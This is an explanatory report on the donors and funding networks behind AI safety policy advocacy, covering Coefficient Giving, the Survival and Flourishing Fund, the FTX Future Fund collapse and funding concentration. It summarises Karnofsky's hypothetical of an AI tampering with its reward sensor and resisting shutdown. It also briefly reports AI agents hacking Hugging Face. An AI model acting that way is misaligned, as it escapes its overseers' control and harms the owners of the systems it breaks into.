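# Philanthropic Funding Networks Behind AI Safety Policy Advocacy

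## Who funds AI safety advocacy and why it is disputed

AI safety policy advocacy is the effort to persuade governments to guard against catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. It includes research written for officials, training and salaries for people who go to work on AI policy, and lobbying on particular bills. A small number of wealthy donors pay for much of it. The main donors made their money in software or cryptocurrency and were already giving when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and AI became an everyday political issue.

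"AI safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. As Kahn explained in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022), researchers generally use the term to mean preventing a very powerful future system from destroying humanity. They call work on racial bias, wrongful arrests and other harms from existing software "AI ethics". Kahn described the split between the two camps as entrenched and bitter, and much of the dispute over funding stems from it.

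### The donors and their organisations

The largest funder is the married couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna quit her job as a journalist in 2010 to work out how to give most of it away, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. In 2011 they turned for research to GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most effective charities. The resulting joint project, GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*.

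The organisation adopted its new name as it opened to other donors, but the couple remain in charge. Tuna chairs the operating company's four-person board, and Moskovitz is also a member. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page listed the two as the source of most of the money for its grants and running costs. Outside donors have since given substantial sums, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that most of their money had gone to global health, so it may have changed the AI programme little.

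Jaan Tallinn came to the subject earlier. According to his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he was a founding engineer of Skype and co-founded two organisations that study threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. He now gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. In the fund's unusual selection process, outside evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good the next dollar would do for every application at each level of funding. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, allots money according to each one's estimates, and produces a table of recommended grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls this the S-Process because funders and recommenders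 can simulate many ways of delegating the decision before they settle on one.

The S-Process spreads judgment over several people, but the choice of people still matters. Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, three of them anonymously. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Tallinn has supported, as Fortune (2020) reported. It also lists people assigned to separate "fairness" and "freedom" tracks, which is some evidence of an attempt to broaden the group.

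Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, matters mainly because of a large unconditional contribution he made to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. According to the institute's *Finances* page, he is its largest donor by far and has no formal or informal role in its decisions, while Tallinn, a past donor, is one of its five directors. The institute takes no money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks). It both campaigns and makes grants. Of the $46.2 million it spent in 2025, $26.7 million went to other charities. In the second half of 2023 it joined Tallinn as a funder in the S-Process, so a grantee can receive money from two donors through one application, or from one donor by two routes.

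Sam Bankman-Fried was the newest of the four and the quickest to spend. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, drawing on the fortune he had made from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, said it could in principle manage $1 billion, and listed the safe development of AI among its areas of interest (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It lasted nine months, until FTX went bankrupt.

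### Effective altruism

Three of these four donors have had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Buterin's gift can be explained without the movement, since the Future of Life Institute works on catastrophic risk whatever a donor's philosophy. Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011, and the movement draws on the utilitarian ethics of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Bed nets that protect children from malaria were an early favourite because, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), they cost very little relative to the lives they can save.

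Open Philanthropy turned this outlook into three tests for choosing a cause. The problem should be important, meaning it affects many people or affects them severely. It should be neglected, because the first million dollars in an empty field usually does more than the hundredth million in a crowded one. It should also be tractable, meaning someone has a credible way to make progress. These tests rule out many causes that other donors value. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that many in the movement would fund malaria prevention over a local food bank, and that for years they considered climate change a poor choice for funding.

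The movement also gives career advice, including "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate most of the pay. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement, pitched the idea to Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate, according to Fortune (2022). Bankman-Fried went into trading and then founded FTX. In 2022, MacAskill was on the Future Fund's team.

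Effective altruism began with causes such as bed nets and came to AI through longtermism, the view that people who will live in the far future count morally, much as people alive now do. If humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive today, so preventing extinction could outweigh almost any other good deed. Effective altruists then apply expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. A one in a thousand chance of saving a million lives therefore scores the same as the certainty of saving a thousand. The result is only as good as the probability used, which is a judgment when the event has no precedent.

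### What the catastrophic risk claims say

Catastrophic risk claims, which hold that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, predate the funding discussed here. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI, at first to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date its change of purpose to 2005, after its staff concluded that such a system might destroy humanity. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays online and was persuaded, in particular by the idea that a system able to improve its own design might quickly become impossible to switch off. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed related ideas in his book *Superintelligence*.

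The clearest statement of why a large donor took up AI safety is Karnofsky's 2016 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he gave the reasons for making AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, which he then led. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but saw two ways they could be catastrophic.

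One risk is misuse, in which a government, terrorist group or other power-seeker gets hold of AI that speeds up the invention of very powerful technologies. The other is accident. Programmers give a system a formally specified goal, which may differ from what they meant, and a more capable system pursues that goal more effectively and less predictably. Karnofsky's example was a system trained to maximise a reward signal, such as the score in a video game. Outside the game, a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, set the reward to its maximum, and then resist being shut down, which would be a correct solution to the problem as specified. Testing might not reveal this behaviour because the opportunity appears only in the real world, and developers racing one another might not wait to look for it.

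Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was highly likely overall, and he said that none of these risks applied to the AI systems of 2016. He based his case on expected value, because he thought the stakes were high enough to make up for the odds. He also considered lost jobs and rising inequality, but was less inclined to fund work on them because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. Critics say the funders passed over nearer harms, a choice Open Philanthropy made openly.

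Tuna was slower to see AI safety as urgent. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said that her heart had been in global health, and that the pace of AI progress and her trust in colleagues closer to the work changed her mind. Open Philanthropy had begun funding AI safety in 2015. So in this case her staff seem to have convinced her, which does not fit the picture of a billionaire hiring people to repeat the billionaire's own opinions. It fits better with the worry that a few people with shared views came to direct a very large budget.

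In 2016 Karnofsky found fairly little overlap between the groups working on AI risks and experienced mainstream AI researchers. By 2023 claims about these risks had spread well beyond those groups. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it.

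### The legal forms

American tax and election law divides political work among several kinds of organisation, and donors who want to influence policy often use more than one.

| Form | Lobbying on bills | Supporting candidates | Donor's tax deduction | Donors' names public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | Banned | Yes | Generally no |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Effectively barred by a penalty tax | Banned | Yes | Yes |
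| Advocacy nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as its main activity | No | Generally no |
| Political action committee (PAC) | Not its purpose | Its main purpose | No | Yes |

The numbers refer to sections of the tax code. For a charity, lobbying means urging legislators to support or oppose specific legislation, or asking the public to urge them. Much policy work falls outside that definition. A charity can publish a balanced study of a bill, comment on an agency's draft rule or train future officials without any of it counting toward its lobbying limit. A foundation that cannot earmark money for lobbying can still give a charity general support, and the charity can then lobby within its own limit.

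Political action committees (PACs) raise and spend money to influence elections. An ordinary PAC gives money to candidates within legal limits. A "super PAC" can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. When an advocacy nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing lists the nonprofit but often not its donors.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* shows how a funder combines these forms. The funder's entities include a public charity, an advocacy nonprofit (the Coefficient Giving Action Fund), and the Good Ventures Foundation. Most of the staff who investigate grants work for a limited liability company that makes no grants itself, so the name on a grant may reveal little about who chose the recipient.

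### The dispute

Critics of this funding disagree with one another. Kahn wrote that many AI ethics researchers would rather see money and talent go toward addressing the harms of existing systems than hypothetical harms. The simplest version of this objection, that AI safety takes money away from work on existing harms, is hard to defend because Moskovitz and Tuna would likely have spent the money on fighting malaria or helping farm animals instead. It is more plausible that AI safety takes attention away from existing harms, because a legislature has time for only so many bills on AI.

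Other critics suspect that the alarm helps the largest AI companies. Under a licensing regime, developers would need government permission to build or release the most advanced systems, and a big company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up. Personal and financial ties add to the suspicion. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a little-known nonprofit, and Campos and Schiff describe close links between the funders and the founders of leading laboratories. They also report that part of the safety community blames OpenAI and Anthropic for speeding up the danger.

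The Trump administration also attacks AI safety advocacy, but on different grounds. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collects remarks from one week in September 2026. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could handicap the United States against other countries. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Sacks's complaint is compatible with the charge of favouring big companies, because a rule could slow a whole industry and still favour its largest members.

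The funders answer that they pay for public work nobody else would do. Tuna argued that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable but no comparable reason to make sure it is deployed safely. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that government moves too slowly and that companies should not regulate themselves. As an example of useful funding, he cited Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. OpenAI called in Redwood to help analyse the breach after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This is good evidence that philanthropy built something useful, but weaker evidence for the value of the money spent on persuading legislators.

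Berger also argued that philanthropy is the right backer for causes that have a strong ethical case but lack majority support. Few would object to this for shrimp welfare or foreign health aid. But when philanthropy funds lobbying, critics are troubled by the lack of majority support, because laws bind people who never agreed to the cause.

The dispute mixes three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the money bought influence, which depends on what laws, appointments and public opinion would have looked like without it. Berger claimed some influence in 2024, when he wrote that without Open Philanthropy's AI grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act". The second is whether the recipients are independent, which depends on what happens to a grantee that reaches a conclusion its donor dislikes. An institute with an unconditional endowment has little to fear,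 while a think tank that must reapply next year may have more. The third is whether the catastrophic risk claims are true, which neither donor influence nor grantee independence can settle. That depends mostly on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, and a list of grants provides little evidence about either.

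## How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving made almost three quarters, by value, of the AI safety grants that major philanthropic funders reported for 2025. It will probably account for about half in 2026. The best current figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where people post projects for donors to support, so it is itself a small part of the field it measures.

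| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker financed mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to very wealthy donors | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
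| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | No figure | – | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's grant process, which Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where donors share evaluators and costs | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m | 3% | $40m | 2% |
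| Five smaller funders | Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $17m | 3% | $53m | 3% |
| Total | | $566m | | $1,852m | |

These sums include both technical research and policy work, which Manifund does not separate. They exclude political donations, government grants and spending on safety teams inside AI companies. Advocacy groups draw on this pool of money, but funding for policy groups alone could be more or less concentrated.

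### How solid the figures are

Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is the most reliable of the large ones. Manifund calculated it from two public lists of grants, $324.3 million from the funder's AI programme and $85 million from its programme on global catastrophic risks, which also include pandemics. Many of the 2026 figures are much less reliable. Longview's comes from a hiring page the organisation has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's is extrapolated from its June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and it had not published a list of recipients by November.

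The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving is its allocation to all catastrophic risks. By the November update, its public lists showed only $287 million for 2026, but Manifund knew of three large awards missing from them, including $160 million to Resolution. Adding all three brings the known total to about $527 million. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* put the funder's giving across all causes at $2 billion for the year, with roughly half going to global health charities. If catastrophic risks and global health each received exactly $1 billion, nothing would remain for farm animals, housing or science, so at least one of those two figures is probably rounded up.

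Some money appears in the table more than once. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund pays some of its grants through Manifund. Joint projects can also cause double counting. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million from Astralis and Macroscopic for work on countries other than the United States and China, and either funder could include the full sum in its total. These overlaps are small next to $1.85 billion.

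The overlap between donors matters more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, well above its forecast for all its rounds combined, and Moskovitz is paying $29 million of that. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting by donor instead of by organisation raises his and Tuna's share from 54% to about 56%, assuming Coefficient Giving's whole budget is theirs.

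Some of the funders listed separately also share judges. Nate Soares, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, is now an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. The head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. An applicant who fails to persuade someone at one funder may therefore have to persuade the same person at another.

### The concentration index

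Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index. To calculate it, write each funder's share of the total as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A field with one funder scores 1 on the index, and a field with ten equal funders scores 0.1. Squaring each funder's share gives extra weight to large shares, so many tiny funders barely affect the score. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score.

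The sum of the funders' squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.54 in 2025. Coefficient Giving's 72% share contributed 0.52 of that, Longview 0.01, and all the others together slightly less than 0.01. A field with two equal funders would score 0.50. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies called a market highly concentrated above 0.18, but those guidelines are for companies competing for customers, so the comparison with charity is loose.

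The index falls to 0.33 on the expected 2026 figures, the same score as a field with three equal funders. Coefficient Giving's budget more than doubles, but the other funders' combined giving rises faster, from about $157 million to about $852 million. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for more than a third of that increase.

Coefficient Giving would still account for 66% of 2025 funding if Manifund's total included $26.7 million for the Future of Life Institute and $30 million for Astralis. Manifund's table omits the Future of Life Institute, which reported giving $26.7 million to other charities that year, although its published list of 2025 grants comes to only $7.1 million. The table also has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

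The 2026 result depends more on which grants are counted. Without the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants outsiders cannot yet check, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. If a quarter of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion went to pandemics and other risks unrelated to AI, its share would be 47%. The field is probably becoming less concentrated, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

### Why published totals differ so widely

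Critics have published much larger estimates, mostly because they count different things. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping groups that warn of AI catastrophe. In November, Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, cited her research as evidence that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI.

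Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 put the total at $2.9 billion. That total mixes past grants with projections of future ones, so the difference between her two figures does not measure what donors gave in the eleven months between them. The scale is still plausible, because Manifund, a sympathetic compiler, has a higher total than Weiss-Blatt, a hostile one. By November 2026, Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from public sources, listed $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders, going back to 2007. Some of its entries, however, are lump estimates with no list of grants behind them.

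The largest estimate comes from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group that wants federal law to override state AI rules. The group's paper, *The $43 Billion Machine*, adds $5.9 billion that donors have already spent to $37.8 billion they have promised. Promises make up 86% of the total, and the estimate relies heavily on pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their shares in the company.

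A total calculated this way rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. The same method would now give a total for the "machine" well over twice as large, even if no advocacy group had received another dollar. The founders also haven't promised all of this money to AI safety.

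The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion figure is a reasonable guide to the wealth of a loosely connected group of donors, but it greatly overstates what they have spent on AI policy. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which supports about a dozen causes, and it also counts donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings and their gifts to Democratic candidates. Global health takes a large part of Coefficient Giving's budget. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, much of it for malaria.

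### What a dominant donor can do

Coefficient Giving can create organisations. Its *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is a call for founders to start AI safety organisations, with a list of initiatives the funder would like to see. It offers from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, described headhunting founders as part of the job and estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. Many small donors can sustain a popular group, but they would struggle to agree on a new one, recruit its director and guarantee its funding for the first few years.

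A dominant funder also influences work it never discusses with anyone. Salaries are the main cost of a small research or policy group, so whoever approves most of the budgets has a large say in salaries across the field. Researchers also notice which projects get funded and plan accordingly. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious safety research. Braun did not blame one donor, and cautious employers could cause the same problem, but a preference for low-risk projects would be harder for researchers to avoid if it came from a single dominant funder than if it came from one funder among twenty.

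Because the field has few comparable funders, hiring trouble at Open Philanthropy could also slow a whole line of research. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research there, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the organization's funding in that area. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

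This concentration hurts rejected applicants most. In Manifund's table, the funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving runs open calls on particular subjects but finds most of its grants through its own research. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. A group that loses Coefficient Giving's support will find few other funders able to replace a large grant. One big alternative, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in 2022.

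Having several funders helps protect a group against losing one, but the protection might be weaker than the number of funders suggests, because it depends on how much each contributes. The research group FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments from backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). How well it could survive the loss of one backer depends on how that total divides. On Lightcone Commons, donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one donor brings $90 million and another $10 million, they pay $900,000 and $100,000 towards a $1 million project, which would lose 90% of its money if the larger donor left.

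The platform exists partly because donors tend to wait for one another. Unlike investors, who want to enter a good company early while shares are cheap, donors would rather go last, because if somebody else pays, they can spend their money on something else. A very large funder may therefore end up paying the full cost without having tried to dominate.

Coefficient Giving has itself called for more funders. In a post summarised by Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it said that dependence on a few major donors makes the field fragile and leaves gaps in the research. The columnist Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, urged the field to diversify before newly rich employees of AI companies start giving. Their money would lower the concentration index, but it would also tie more of the field's funding to the value of AI companies.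 Many donors could then lose money in the same crash, a risk the index doesn't measure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already heavily exposed to the value of AI companies.

### The democratic objection

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who wrote *Just Giving*, objects to concentrated philanthropy on grounds that apply even when the donors are sincere and their projects work. He debated Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, in July 2026. Asterisk, the magazine that hosted the debate, published it as *What should we do about all this AI money?* and disclosed that it receives money from Coefficient Giving. Reich himself sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from it.

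Reich defined big philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence. That makes it a form of power, which he argued calls for scrutiny in a democracy, though donors often expect gratitude. Voters cannot remove a donor as they can a legislator. People also subsidise donors through the tax system, even when they disagree with the cause.

Reich saw a proper role for large donors. They can pay for long experiments that governments and companies would not risk, gather evidence on the results, and then ask a legislature to adopt whatever worked. He called this an audition for public legitimacy. He thought the danger of plutocracy grew as donors tried more directly to change public policy.

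Berger saw a billionaire's gift as an extension of what a person does when giving a few hundred dollars, since each is acting on a personal idea of a better world. He argued that demanding a public justification for such gifts would leave too little room for individual freedom. He also argued that philanthropy can act for people whom elections serve badly, when politicians have little reason to. Those who would benefit most from a malaria vaccine do not vote in the United States, and people who would move into new housing cannot yet vote in the city that has to approve it.

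Reich accepted that donors express their values by giving but denied that this entitled them to tax breaks and weak accountability. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in America. Reich said that he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but not the money to impose them on a school system.

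Reich is more persuasive on the difference between small and large gifts. A funder with half the field's money can often decide whether a policy group exists, which someone who gives $200 cannot do. His point about subsidies is weaker for direct lobbying, because gifts to advocacy nonprofits are not tax-deductible. Berger conceded part of that point anyway, saying that the tax treatment of donated shares and the design of charitable deductions favour the rich.

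Berger's best argument is about people without votes. It extends to future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and have no say over AI laws today, but it is weaker for people alive now, who can vote.

AI safety advocacy only partly passes Reich's audition. Elected legislators make the final decision on a bill, but nobody can test ways of preventing human extinction in a small trial and show them the results, so they have to rely on expert judgment. The same donors may fund the research, some of the advisers who explain it to legislators, and the groups that lobby for the bill. More billionaires giving on the same terms would lower the Herfindahl index but would not solve this problem.

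## FTX Future Fund money and its collapse

The FTX Future Fund made grants for less than nine months in 2022. After FTX failed, some grantees lost money the fund had promised them, and others faced demands to return money they had already spent. The collapse is also the closest the field has come to an experiment on whether donors' money was producing the warnings about AI.

### How the fund chose its grantees

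Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the Future Fund's money, and the fund did not disclose an endowment, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (ABI) 2023 summary of Reuters reporting. Payments came from several legal entities, including the nonprofit FTX Foundation and companies that later went bankrupt, which mattered once lawyers began tracing the money.

The fund's staff described their grants in detail in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022). In about four months, they had made 262 grants and investments worth roughly $132 million through three routes.

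| Route | Who chose | Grants | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Over 100 outsiders with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars | 168 | $31m | $11m |
| Open call | Staff and advisers, from over 1,700 applications | 69 | $26m | $5m |
| Staff-led | Staff, from projects they already knew about | 25 | $73m | $5m |

AI accounted for 76 grants and about $20 million, or 15% of the total. Efforts to build the effective altruism movement received $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. Some of the movement-building money probably helped AI safety too, since the same groups often do both.

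Most of the AI grants the staff chose to describe paid for research or training. The largest was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. Cornell University received $1.5 million for a mathematician's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and up to $490,000 went to a summer programme for as many as 100 students. Fewer grants paid for policy work. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million to employ a researcher and an assistant for three years to work on AI policy and skilled immigration. A grant of up to $250,000 paid for repeating a well-known survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

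The fund's novel feature was regranting, in which it gave each regrantor a budget and approved most of their recommendations within 72 hours, after checking for possible harms and conflicts of interest. It paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and paid them extra if it later backed a project they had started. It kept their names private, so outsiders could not know whom to approach. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

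The staff hoped the open call would bring in technology founders from outside their circle, but it mostly didn't. The applications that interested them came largely from people already working in these areas or in effective altruism. One reader of the update reasonably objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop an idea. Regranting did better at finding unfamiliar projects, but the regrantors shared the fund's values. Nick Beckstead, the update's lead author, had himself made grants at Open Philanthropy. The Future Fund gave the field a second large source of money but added much less independent judgment about what to fund.

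### The Anthropic investment

FTX invested far more in Anthropic than the Future Fund earmarked for AI safety. DeepLearning.AI's *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, citing The New York Times, reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic. The Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, so counting the full total as philanthropy overstates the grants by a factor of about 18.

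According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, Bankman-Fried bought the Anthropic shares in 2021, before the Future Fund opened, through an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay. Anthropic was then worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024), so $500 million should have bought about 15% of it. Unchained put the stake at 8%, presumably because Anthropic had since issued shares to other investors. Moskovitz, another AI safety donor, also had a stake in the company.

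The shares belonged to the bankrupt group, so the proceeds went towards paying its debts. In 2024 the bankruptcy managers agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, at nearly $500 million, was a company associated with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, according to court documents cited in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth. At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

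That gain helped repay the people Bankman-Fried had defrauded. Axios listed the Anthropic shares, a rebound in cryptocurrency prices and the reconstruction of FTX's chaotic records as the main reasons for the unexpectedly large recovery. In October 2024, FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full (Fortune, 2024). By then Bankman-Fried was serving a 25-year prison sentence.

### How clawback works

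FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments, according to ABI. Researchers at top universities were among those left without promised money.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. In a bankruptcy, the company's remaining assets form an estate, which its managers use to pay the company's creditors. They can enlarge the estate by demanding the return of certain earlier payments, which is known as clawback. American law gives them two main ways to do this.

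A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which here began in mid-August 2022. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying off one creditor while leaving the others with nothing. The estate has to show that the payment settled an existing debt and left the recipient better off than if it had been paid through the bankruptcy with the other creditors. Grants fit this rule awkwardly because a gift usually settles no debt, although a signed promise to pay might count as a debt.

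The estate can bring fraudulent transfer claims over payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, which covers everything the Future Fund paid out. It can win by showing either that the company made the transfer to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value in return. Charities are vulnerable to the second argument because a donor receives nothing that creditors could sell. Either argument can succeed even if the recipient did nothing wrong and did not know about the fraud.

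Passing the money through a separate foundation offers only limited protection, since the estate can sometimes pursue later recipients. A charity that has already spent its grant as agreed could still owe the full amount.

The estate had two years from the filing, until November 2024, to bring these claims. To preserve a claim beyond that date, it had to sue or get a signed agreement extending the deadline; a letter demanding repayment was not enough. The Block's *FTX sues exploiter who filed bankruptcy claim, Scaramucci, Storybook Brawl developers* (2024) counted some 25 suits that FTX filed as the deadline approached. After the deadline, grantees who had neither been sued nor agreed to an extension were generally safe, at least under American bankruptcy law.

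Suing did not guarantee that FTX would recover donations. In July 2025 it agreed to drop its lawsuits against six political organisations from which it had sought about $28.75 million, according to *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025).

### Three recipients

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests, had the easiest decision about whether to return its FTX money, because it had not spent most of its $1.25 million grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the center said the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return the full sum. It also acknowledged that the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and were less likely to raise more. In 2024 it returned the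 grant, minus legal and administrative costs.

The Center for AI Safety received much more, $6.5 million. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the centre for records about the payments. The request did not itself demand repayment, and it is unclear whether the centre returned any of the money.

The Center for Applied Rationality fared worst of the three. It teaches reasoning techniques and was the legal home of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. FTX sued both organizations on 13 May 2024 to recover transfers it alleged were fraudulent, according to the court docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). About $5 million was in dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said this was roughly $4 million in grants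 and a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid towards the purchase of a hotel. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reported $4.9 million in transfers plus the deposit, based on the court filings.

FTX accused the centre of ignoring its messages for months. Habryka admitted leaving some unanswered on the advice of every lawyer he had consulted, and later called that advice "kind of a mistake". Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all the money before FTX failed. It offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka said the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer. He also asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, but it declined.

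Lightcone settled the case for $1.7 million, which it paid with help from Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of his Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka estimates in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka, 2024) that Lightcone returned about half of its FTX money and spent another 15% on lawyers.

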